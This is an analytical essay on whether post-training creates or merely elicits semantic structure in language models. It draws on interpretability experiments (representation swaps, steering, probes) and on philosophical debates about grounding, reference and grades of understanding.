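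Checkpoints from throughout pretraining would make the test more informative. Suppose emotions begin to form clear groups halfway through pretraining. The researchers could tune one checkpoint from before that point and one from after it. After tuning, the earlier checkpoint should also have the groups if tuning can create them, but not if tuning can only use groups that already exist.

The results from networks trained from random weights suggest that the answer may depend on how much tuning the model gets. The researchers should repeat the test with tuning sets ranging from a thousand examples to many millions. If the groups appear in the earlier copy only with the largest sets, tuning can create semantic structure, but a typical small tuning set probably doesn't.

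## Testing whether the model uses the structure

The base version of Llama-3-8B arranges numbers by size but does no better than chance at picking the larger of two, so a property that a probe can read may have little effect on a model's answers. The property may be a by-product of some other computation, or later layers may get the same information from somewhere else. Testing whether the model uses the structure therefore requires changing it and checking how the answers change.

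### Turning a spider into an ant

One way to test whether a model uses a property in its hidden states is to change the property's value and check whether the model gives the right answer for the new value. This is a better test than checking whether the answers get worse, since damaging enough of the hidden states would ruin any answer. For example, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't mention a spider, but a model probably has to identify one to arrive at 8. If the model uses a direction for spiders, replacing "spider" with "ant" in its hidden states should change the answer to 6. An answer of 40 would show only that the replacement had broken something. The same replacement should also leave the model's answer for the number of legs on a dog at 4.

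*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes this experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. It finds the directions with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, the lens averages the effect that a small change in one token's hidden state has on the final hidden states of that token and later ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

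The average covers the tokens of a thousand texts. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the model's output table gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Pushing a hidden state along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that word now or later.

Let the columns of $V$ be the directions for "spider" and "ant". The swap first works out how much of each direction the hidden state contains, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. It then exchanges the two amounts, an operation written $\sigma$:

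$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

A hidden state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything outside these two directions stays the same.

The swap changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the spider direction already contained some of the number 8.

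If several computations use the same direction, one swap should change several answers. Replacing the direction for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match China. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 swaps, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may represent small numbers along directions other than those for the number words, so these failures don't show that it ignores numbers.

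### A direction or just a word

Steering can also change an answer simply by making one word more likely, which reveals nothing about how the model chose the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested for this in models that call software tools, such as a weather service or a calculator. For each tool, they averaged the hidden states of two or three requests that need it, then steered with the difference between two tools' averages. In eight tuned models, this switched the call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of 210 ordered pairs of tools. Without steering, the models named the chosen tool in at most 1% of pairs, and random vectors of the same length switched at most three pairs.

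These results come from steering at the last layer, where a change can affect only the first token of the answer. Four of the tools had names starting with "get", and steering never switched a call from one of these to another. Near the last layer, a direction built only from the output vectors for the tools' names worked at least as well as the steering direction. But in the middle layers, the steering direction switched more calls than the name-based one in all three models that Wu and colleagues studied in depth. The middle-layer result is much better evidence that the models use the direction to choose a tool.

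The direction was also fairly coarse. On a list of real services grouped by subject, steering could move a call to a service on another subject, such as finance, but it failed in every sampled attempt to switch between services on the same subject.

### Reading Spanish in four tasks

Whether a model uses a structure can depend on the task. In another experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the model read passages whose language was obvious but never named. It had to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched language partway through.

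For a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" was readable from the hidden states in all four tasks. Replacing it with "French" in the hidden states at the question's tokens made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as the author. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it. The results were similar across eight passages.

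A probe would have found the language in every task, but the swap affected only two of them. The model must still use some information about the language to continue a Spanish text. The swap left the hidden states of the passage unchanged, so the model could get the language from those. The model could also encode the language in a second format that the lens doesn't read. The experiment therefore shows only that a particular direction is unimportant for a particular task, not that the model doesn't use the information.

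The part of a representation that affects the answer can also be small. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a vector for the unstated concept by averaging hidden states, without using the lens. They split this vector into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping that part alone gave the predicted answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also kept the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers, its success rate fell to 6%.

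Some of this contrast comes from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the output. The contrast is still a problem for comparisons based on geometry alone. A silhouette score or a cosine between whole hidden states may depend mostly on the part that hardly affects the answer. Tuning could rearrange that part without changing the model's reasoning, or it could change the small part that does affect the answer and barely change the silhouette score.

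### Knowledge that base models don't apply

*Using What You Know* (ICLR 2026) applies the distinction between having and using to the two stages of training by comparing base models with models that have had further supervised training. According to its abstract, base models learn the basic knowledge that the test questions require but fail to use it appropriately. Supervised training teaches a model to align its semantic representations with the prompt so that it can give coherent responses.

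This fits the elicitation reading well and indicates that tuning changes the hidden states as well as the output. However, the abstract names no models or tasks and gives no figures. It also mentions no intervention, so the alignment could cause the better answers or be a side effect of preparing them. The result would also be more informative if the base models had received worked examples.

Better task performance can be mistaken for better semantic structure. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models matched human similarity judgements significantly better than untuned ones, and that their representations clustered more tightly by semantic category. The models judged similarities among three items at a time. Tuning could have brought them closer to human judgements by making them better at this task, without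 changing how they arrange the concepts when they read ordinary text.

### Steering towards analogies in seven pairs

Xu's experiment with analogies is a more direct comparison of use before and after tuning. In seven pairs of models, Xu steered with the direction for analogies while the model answered a request for a technical explanation. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the grades for analogy ($a$), fluency ($f$) and relevance ($r$), each from 1 to 5:

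$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/a + 1/f + 1/r}.$$

The table gives the best score for each model and the cosine between the base and tuned directions. The third column gives the best match between any layer of the base model and any layer of the tuned one. The fourth compares both models at the layer where steering worked best in the tuned model.

| Pair | Base score | Tuned score | Highest cosine | Cosine at same layer |
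|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

The scores broadly fit Xu's explanation that exposure to instructions makes an existing direction effective. Steering had almost no effect in Gemma's base models, while the scores for Qwen's base models were much closer to those of their tuned versions. The Gemma result supports elicitation, because the direction is present before the model can use it. A separate tuning stage may not be essential, since the pretraining of Qwen's base models included instruction data.

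There is good evidence that tuned models use the direction. On 300 test prompts, steering raised the tuned Gemma-2-9B's score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22. Subtracting the direction on prompts that naturally call for analogies made the analogies worse. Fifteen human raters also judged answers from three of the tuned models, and their average analogy rating was 1.32 without steering and 3.16 with it, so the effect doesn't depend on having a model grade the answers.

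The evidence about base models is weaker. Gemma's base models scored about 1.2 for relevance in every condition, so even perfect analogies in perfect prose would give an overall score of only 2.43. A low overall score could therefore mean either that the direction does nothing or that it produces excellent analogies about the wrong subject. The tuned Gemma-2-9B also scored 3.22 without steering, so about 1.9 points of its 2.5-point lead over the base model don't come from the direction.

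For Qwen, the comparison includes no unsteered scores for the base models, so we can't tell how much of the 14-billion-parameter model's 3.05 came from steering, and "partly effective" may be too generous. The 0.09 gap between the base and tuned versions also comes from the 100 prompts Xu used to choose the layers. On the 300 test prompts, the tuned version scored 3.78 with steering. If the base version still scored 3.05 on those prompts, the gap would be 0.73, close to Llama's 0.77.

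Xu also measured how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities, using the KL divergence

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v},$$

which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. This doesn't require the model to follow instructions, so it is better suited to base models. The shift was 0.094 at the best layer of the tuned Gemma-2-9B and at most 0.018 at any layer of the base version. But it was only 0.004 in the tuned Qwen-2.5-32B, which Xu explains by saying that the direction was already connected to the output. If a small shift can mean either that a direction is fully connected or that it isn't connected at all, the measure can't tell the two apart.

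### Three families and one explanation

The cosines don't follow the steering results closely. Llama's highest cosine is below all three of Gemma's, although Llama's base model responded better to steering than Gemma's did. The near-identity in Qwen appears only when Xu searches all combinations of layers. At the same layer, Qwen's cosines (0.17 to 0.46) overlap with Gemma's (0.31 to 0.55) but are mostly lower. Tuning may have moved Qwen's direction to a different layer. The best match could also come from an early layer, where the difference between the two sets of prompts may reflect little more than their wording.

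The seven pairs amount to only three cases, because models in the same family share much of their design and training data. According to Xu's own list, only one of the three families had instruction data in pretraining. If this exposure made no difference, that family would still have a one-in-three chance of ranking first. Gemma, Llama and Qwen also differ in many other ways that might affect steering.

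Wu and colleagues found a similar difference between model families, using newer models and a different task. In the base versions of Gemma and Llama, the right tool could be identified from the hidden states even though the models were poor at writing the call. Gemma still wrote poor calls when given the start of the answer, so the format was not the only obstacle. The base version of Qwen 3 4B wrote good calls with or without this help. However, a separate sentence encoder given only the request worked about as well for identifying the tool, so the base models' hidden states may have encoded the topic of the request rather than a choice of tool.

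Model size may matter as well as exposure to instructions. In Wu and colleagues' steering experiments, tuned models had the smallest advantage over base models at 27 billion parameters, where some base models matched their tuned versions. But in Xu's study, the largest Gemma base model was still far behind its tuned version.

Base models already have working pathways for some behaviours, so Xu's conclusion that tuning creates "the entire causal pathway from geometry to behavior" in Gemma can't be true of every behaviour. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, the effects of individual attention heads before and after tuning correlated at 0.68 for the early group and 0.96 for the late group. Gidi and colleagues studied the heads that are important for subject-verb agreement and found no consistent change across five pairs in how similar those heads are between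 languages, though their measure could miss a change common to all the languages. Any text predictor needs to handle subject-verb agreement and copy answers from the prompt. Explaining a topic by analogy on request is much less common in ordinary text, so tuning may add more there.

### Showing examples instead of retraining

Retraining may not be the only way to get a base model to use a structure it already has. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, tried putting solved problems in the prompt. They placed fruits on a grid and gave the model a random walk across it, written as a list of 48 to 80 fruits, each next to the previous one on the grid. The prompt then listed pairs of fruits in which the second is two steps to the right of the first, and the model had to complete a new pair. If one row contains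 apple, lime, fig and plum, in that order, the partner of "apple" is "fig". The walk never goes from one to the other in a single step.

Lepori and others had found that models represent the grid but fail at the task. Matsutani and colleagues added up to 32 solved problems before the question. Each used the same grid shape with the fruits in different places, so copying an earlier answer wouldn't work. Accuracy rose on all five grid shapes in the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

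The solved problems didn't make the grid easier to read. For most of the grids, the probe maps each fruit $u$ to a point $z_u$ with two coordinates and estimates the probability that fruits $u$ and $v$ are neighbours as

$$p_{uv} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\|z_u - z_v\|^2 - \beta)},$$

so fruits at nearby points count as neighbours. The probe's AUROC stayed about the same with any number of solved problems. The grid itself needs nothing beyond which fruits appear next to each other in the list, so it is no evidence of structure beyond co-occurrence. The interesting change is in what the model does with it.

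To measure that, Matsutani and colleagues erased the grid from the hidden states. If $\bar{h}$ is the average over all fruits and $\Pi$ projects onto the probe's directions, the edit is

$$h' = h - \Pi(h - \bar{h}).$$

The edit erases the grid by removing every difference between fruits along the directions that encode it. Because the model might hold copies of the grid elsewhere, the researchers then fitted a new probe to the remaining activations and repeated the edit. Erasing the grid lowered the probability of the correct answer more than erasing random directions did, and this difference was larger with solved problems than without them.

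Part of that increase was almost inevitable, because a model that does little better than guessing can't score much worse when the grid is removed. The experiment still rules out that the models improved only through a shortcut that bypasses the grid. Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts, such as eliminating unlikely candidates, explain some of the gain, and that the models still use the grid only partially.

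Adding solved problems to the prompt also changed the directions that encode the grid. The evidence is that probes trained on prompts with solved problems failed on prompts without them, although the weights and the final question were the same. The researchers also report that the average hidden state shifted at nearly a right angle to the probe's directions, but this adds little, because a random vector in a space of 2,560 dimensions would typically lie about 88 degrees from a given plane. If a longer prompt can move a structure this far, the low cosine Xu found between Gemma's directions before and after tuning doesn't show that tuning built a new structure.

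For this task, then, the base models could represent the grid and use it without any change to their weights. This weakens the case that a model needs further training to use the structure. But solved problems are themselves questions with answers, so they may do for one prompt what tuning does permanently. They also make the prompt long, since the walks in 32 of them contain roughly 1,500 to 2,600 fruits. The main experiments used Qwen3, which may have seen instruction data in pretraining, as Qwen-2.5 did, so its ability to learn from examples may not come from ordinary text alone. Matsutani and colleagues leave the effects of supervised tuning and reinforcement learning to future work.

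### Claude before and after post-training

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also compares a production Claude model with its base model. The two models differ while they are still processing the user's message. In one prompt, the user reports taking Tylenol and says the pain is gone. The top words read from the post-trained model at that point included "unsafe" and "dangerous" for a dangerous dose of 8,000 mg, and "safe" for a normal dose of 1,000 mg. The base model's top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

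Nine prompts that mention a bereavement in passing gave a similar result. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked highly in both models during the reply, and both replies expressed sympathy. In the post-trained model, these words also ranked at or near the top during the user's message, more so than in the base model. The base model therefore has these concepts and uses them when it writes the reply. Post-training seems to make them available earlier, which fits the view that it elicits existing concepts better than the view that it creates new ones. This change may still affect behaviour a good deal, because an early assessment can influence the whole reply.

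The base model may also represent the overdose in a form that the lens doesn't detect. The lens finds concepts that the model is ready to put into words, and a linear probe trained on safe and unsafe doses might find the distinction in both versions. The comparison also can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of the rest of post-training.

Some of what post-training adds has no obvious effect on the answer. The researchers made the model begin its reply by choosing an option it had earlier rejected in a comparison with no clearly right answer. The word "BUT" then ranked much higher in the post-trained model's hidden states than in the base model's. Yet in 88% of cases the post-trained model argued for the option it had been made to choose. Removing the direction for "BUT" would show whether it influences the argument in a less obvious way.

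These comparisons between the base and post-trained models rely on reading hidden states, whereas the swaps that show a model using the structure were done in post-trained models. Swapping the spider for the ant could also be tried in the base model, since the prompt is an ordinary unfinished sentence and needs no chat format. If the base model also changed its answer from 8 to 6, its use of that concept could not have come from post-training.

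## Judging whether the structure amounts to understanding

Suppose that swapping the spider for the ant also works in a base model. The model would then have a semantic structure and use it, but someone could still deny that it understands anything about spiders, because it has never seen one and was trained only to predict text. Whether this matters is a philosophical question, and the answer affects which experiments are relevant and what instruction tuning could add.

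### Can form alone teach meaning?

Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Their conclusion follows if two premises are right. The first is that meaning is a relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate. Text contains only the expressions, which they call form. The second is that a learner can't recover the speaker's intentions from form without a way to make and test guesses about them.

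Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell the thought experiment behind this argument. Two English speakers on neighbouring desert islands telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers each islander in the other's place. The octopus has never come across a coconut on land, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the people reading them.

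Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail sooner or later, for example when an islander asks how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. They therefore change the story so that the islanders never detect the octopus. The new version no longer depends on a risky prediction, but as a result, no experiment on a model's answers can count against it.

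A better reply is that form can reveal much about what produced it. The Othello model received only lists of moves, yet its hidden states encoded the board. Intentions are much harder to infer than the colours of discs, but Bender and Koller's argument doesn't show that inferring them is impossible. They could answer that the model recovered the pattern of the board without learning that anyone was playing a game. That is true, but it concedes that a learner trained only on form can learn more than form.

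On this view, ordinary instruction tuning shouldn't help in principle, because it supplies more text and never tests the model's own answers. Preference training is less clear, because it scores those answers by what people prefer, which is a crude way to test guesses about what they want.

### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that meaning lies in the relations among internal states. Their view resembles older theories that a word's meaning is its role in thought and inference. For example, part of the meaning of "bachelor" is its connection with "unmarried" and "male", and part of the meaning of "larger" is what it lets someone conclude about two objects. If meaning is a role of this kind, a model whose states have the right relations has at least some of the meaning, regardless of whether it has senses or which stage of training produced the relations.

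This makes geometry direct evidence of meaning, although distances are only part of a concept's role. In Cacioli's test, the base version of Llama-3-8B arranged numbers by size but could not pick the larger of two, so it had some of the geometry of "larger" without the inferences. The swap from spider to ant is better evidence of a role, because changing one internal state changed the conclusion as the concept requires.

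The main objection is that many different networks of relations are coherent, and something has to connect one of them to the actual world. A circle of twelve evenly spaced points fits the months and the hours on a clock face equally well. Links to "snow" and "beach" don't settle which of the two the circle represents, because those words are also just points in the network. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that at least some of the representations must connect with the world more directly.

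This objection is strong against the claim that relations alone determine what a word refers to, but weaker against the claim that they supply part of its meaning. A network of relations among many thousands of words is irregular, so it may fit very few things other than the world that people write about. But even if it fit only that world, this would show only that an observer could match the two, and it is debatable whether that would make the model's states about the world.

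### What makes a vector about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a puzzle that Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. Similarly, vectors in a language model lead only to more vectors. Researchers use the word "grounding" for several proposed solutions, such as linking words to images, other words or a database of facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that each of these connects one representation to another, which leaves unexplained how any of them connects to the world.

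Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. Its vector for "football" would be closely linked to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but the network would still have only recordings. The recordings carry much more information about the world than text does, but they regard this as a difference of degree. They conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference.

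The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for reference. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. This history explains how a representation can be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, because carrying that information isn't its function. Neurons that evolved to detect edges do misrepresent what is there if they respond when there is no edge.

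Language models meet the information condition fairly easily, because people who have encountered dogs write about them, and that text shapes the models' vectors. This causal chain is long, like the one that connects most people to quarks. Tuning matters for the selection condition, which is harder to meet. In a blog post about the final version, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when developers tune a model for factual accuracy, its success depends on how the world is, and that internal states that help it give true answers persist because of the information they carry. The 2023 version gave particular weight to models tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

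### Would instruction tuning be enough?

The argument depends on selection for accuracy, but the instruction-tuning loss has no term for accuracy. It rewards a model for reproducing the given answer, so an answer naming Sydney as the capital of Australia would train the model just as effectively as the correct one. If the developers chose the answers because they are true, information about the world does help the model match them, and instruction tuning would indirectly select for accuracy. But pretraining on a carefully edited encyclopedia would do so in much the same way, so the two stages would differ only in how strongly they select for it.

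Preference training doesn't select purely for truth either, because raters reward answers that seem true to them, and a model can score well by agreeing with their mistakes. Training that checks answers automatically, such as by running a program the model has written, comes closer, but only in a narrow area.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough, especially where strict rules apply. In Othello, tracking the board helps a model predict the next legal move, so training may select for internal states that track it. On this account, the Othello model's states could refer to board positions without any tuning.

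This account also implies that a state could gain reference during tuning without changing. Du and colleagues found nearly the same truth direction in base and tuned models. If tuning preserved that direction because it helped the model answer accurately, the direction might refer to facts only in the tuned model. Comparing the geometry of the two models can't reveal this difference, because geometry doesn't show why training kept a state. Researchers could test for such selection by tuning one copy of a base model on accurate answers and another on equally fluent answers of mixed accuracy. If the truth direction weakened only in the second copy, selection for accuracy would be helping to maintain it.

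The conditions for reference may be too easy to meet. In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also set the internal states of a PID controller, a device that can hold an oven at a steady temperature, so that it behaves successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that such a device represents temperature, because they say a system can have representations without having a mind or understanding language. Even a complete solution to their problem would therefore leave the question of understanding open.

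Others dispute how much they have solved. *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) defends the more limited claim that language models may have a derivative form of reference, which depends on human language. This seems a reasonable description of a text-only model, which is connected to dogs only through what people have written about them.

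### Grades of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz reject a simple choice between understanding and imitation and instead distinguish grades of understanding. Each grade depends on a kind of internal organisation that researchers can find inside a network, so probes and interventions give direct evidence about whether and how far a model understands.

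Models use several mechanisms in parallel, as Beckmann and Queloz themselves stress, which makes understanding harder to judge. A network could contain a compact rule for addition and still get most of its answers from memorised fragments. Finding the rule would then show a capacity for understanding that contributes little to the answers. Disabling each mechanism separately could help show how much it contributes, provided the others don't compensate.

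Wolfgang Stegemann, also commenting on the blog post, objects to any approach of this kind. He argues that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing in principle. This argument would rule out understanding in every language model, whatever its hidden states contained. But it would also rule out understanding in the brain, unless something distinguishes the brain from a very complicated thermometer. Kryszak, who largely agrees with Stegemann, raises the same question about how the chemistry of the brain acquires meaning.

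The table sets out what each position requires.

| Position | What the two stages must produce | What decides the matter | What instruction tuning could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | A link from expressions to speakers' intentions | A relation to something outside language | Nothing in principle |
| Piantadosi and Hill | States related to one another as concepts are | Geometry, together with use | Relations that the base model lacks |
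| Coelho Mollo and Millière | States that training selected for carrying information about the world | Reference | Selection for accuracy, if the answers are accurate |
| Beckmann and Queloz | Mechanisms that unify cases, facts or principles | Geometry for the lowest grade, mechanisms in use for higher ones | Mechanisms that the base model lacks |

### Where does David think the wine is?

A false-belief task tests whether someone can keep track of what another person wrongly believes. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to 41 open-weight models. In one passage, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the correct continuation is "garage". In the control version, David is present when Marta moves the wine, so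 the correct continuation is "fridge".

There were 12 scenarios with 16 versions each, or 192 passages. Every passage mentioned both locations twice, and the researchers varied which location came first and which came last, so neither frequency nor position gave away the answer. For each passage they calculated

$$\log p(\text{original location}) - \log p(\text{new location}),$$

which should be positive when the character has a false belief and negative otherwise.

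After correction for the number of tests, 14 of the 41 models were sensitive to what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who each read one passage. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise in accuracy of about 8 percentage points.

Trott and colleagues then used each model's log odds in a regression to predict people's answers. Adding the character's knowledge improved the regression for every model, so the log odds did not fully explain the human pattern. They conclude that language statistics account for some, but not all, of human sensitivity to beliefs.

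That is a fair conclusion about these models, but we can infer much less from it about what text can teach. A model that does worse than people at the task will nearly always leave part of their behaviour unexplained. The five model families date from 2023 and 2024, accuracy rose with size, and the sample excluded the strongest closed models. "Language statistics" here also covers everything these networks learned from text and, for some of them, from instruction tuning, not just which words occur together.

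The models better reproduced the effect of the final sentence's wording. Both people and models chose the original location more often when the sentence said that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere than when it said that the character "looks for" the object. The human effect was near the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that people often write "thinks" about uncertain or false beliefs, so a learner could pick up the association from text. That association alone would produce the right answer in many false-belief passages, so the control versions are necessary.

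Instruction tuning made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for model size and the amount of training text. The 21 tuned models averaged 59.4%, which implies about 53% for the 20 base models. But the base models include the Pythia family, which has no tuned versions in the study, so the raw gap isn't a fair measure of tuning's effect. Both the base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B were among the best performers.

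Completing a sentence might put tuned models at a disadvantage, so Trott and colleagues also asked those 21 models a direct question in their usual chat format. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve. The sentence-completion format therefore explains little of the gap between models and people.

The models' sensitivity to what a character saw is some evidence that their internal states have the relations Piantadosi and Hill require. It is weaker evidence of reference, because David and his wine are fictional, so the models have no facts about them to track. Bender and Koller could point to the gap between models and people, but their objection would remain if the gap closed. To assess the grade of understanding, researchers would have to find out how the models produce their answers. They could edit a model's representation of where David believes the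 wine is, then check whether its answer about David changes while its answer about the wine's actual location stays the same.

### Robins, penguins and bits

Human categories have an internal structure as well as boundaries. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with human data from three studies from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and took its hidden states from every layer, as well as its fixed input vector.

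The researchers used an algorithm called k-means to sort the vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. They measured how well the groups matched the categories using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat much larger models. BERT learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so next-token prediction isn't the only objective that produces such categories, and it may not be the best.

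Shani and colleagues also report an average of about 0.45 for the fixed input vectors, but the highest score for these vectors in their appendix is 0.29. Most models trained on next-token prediction score below 0.10. The claim that the layers merely improve categories already present in the input vectors is therefore doubtful.

The categories appear during pretraining, before any instruction tuning, so instruction tuning can't have created them. In OLMo-7B, agreement rose from near 0 to about 0.45 within the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. The best agreement then shifted from layer 29 to layer 23.

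The results for typicality were different. Shani and colleagues compared people's typicality ratings with the cosine similarity between each item and its category name. The table gives the rank correlations for three of the models.

| Vectors | 1973 ratings (48 items) | 1975 ratings (552 items) | 1978 ratings (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large, input vectors | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
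| BERT-large, best layer for categories | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B, input vectors | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, best layer for categories | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Agreement with human typicality ratings is a poor test of understanding. Word2vec, a fixed table of word vectors learned from co-occurrence, matched the ratings better than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. If a close match were a sign of understanding, word2vec would understand birds better than Llama does. Agreement with the ratings may still be a good test of how closely a model's geometry resembles human judgements.

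The low scores for Llama don't show that it lacks information about typicality, because a probe might detect information that cosine similarity misses. The researchers chose the layer for its agreement with categories, and a different layer might follow typicality better. They also didn't ask the models which birds are typical. The evidence supports a claim about how the vectors are arranged, but not about what the model could use or output.

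Shani and colleagues go further and argue that language models compress meaning too aggressively. They score a set of groups $C$ for items $X$ with

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c}\|e_i - \bar{e}_c\|^2,$$

where $e_i$ is the vector for item $i$ and $\bar{e}_c$ is the average vector of its group. The information term $I(X;C)$ counts how many bits knowing an item's group provides about which item it is. For eight items in two groups of four, it is 1 bit. The other term measures how spread out the groups are. Lower scores are better, and the models' groups scored lower than the human categories.

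This comparison strongly favours the models. Human categories have no vectors of their own, so the distances have to be measured with a model's vectors, and k-means chooses its groups to make those same squared distances small. Human categories would probably score worse even if the model represented every nuance that people do. Across 13 instruction-tuned models, the score had no significant correlation with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. So there is little reason to read a low score as a loss of meaning.

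Weak typicality is a problem mainly for the claim that models have the same concepts as people. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model's representations have content that doesn't match human concepts, because training selected them for different purposes. Beckmann and Queloz also expect models to organise knowledge differently from people. On either view, a model that placed penguins and robins equally close to "bird" could still represent birds, but with a different standard for what counts as a good example.

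The study used mostly base models and did not compare them with tuned versions, so it can't show whether instruction tuning makes the categories more humanlike. A follow-up could test matched base and tuned models at every layer and also ask each model to rank the birds. If tuning improved the rankings but did not change the vectors, it would have changed how the model uses its categories without making their geometry more humanlike.
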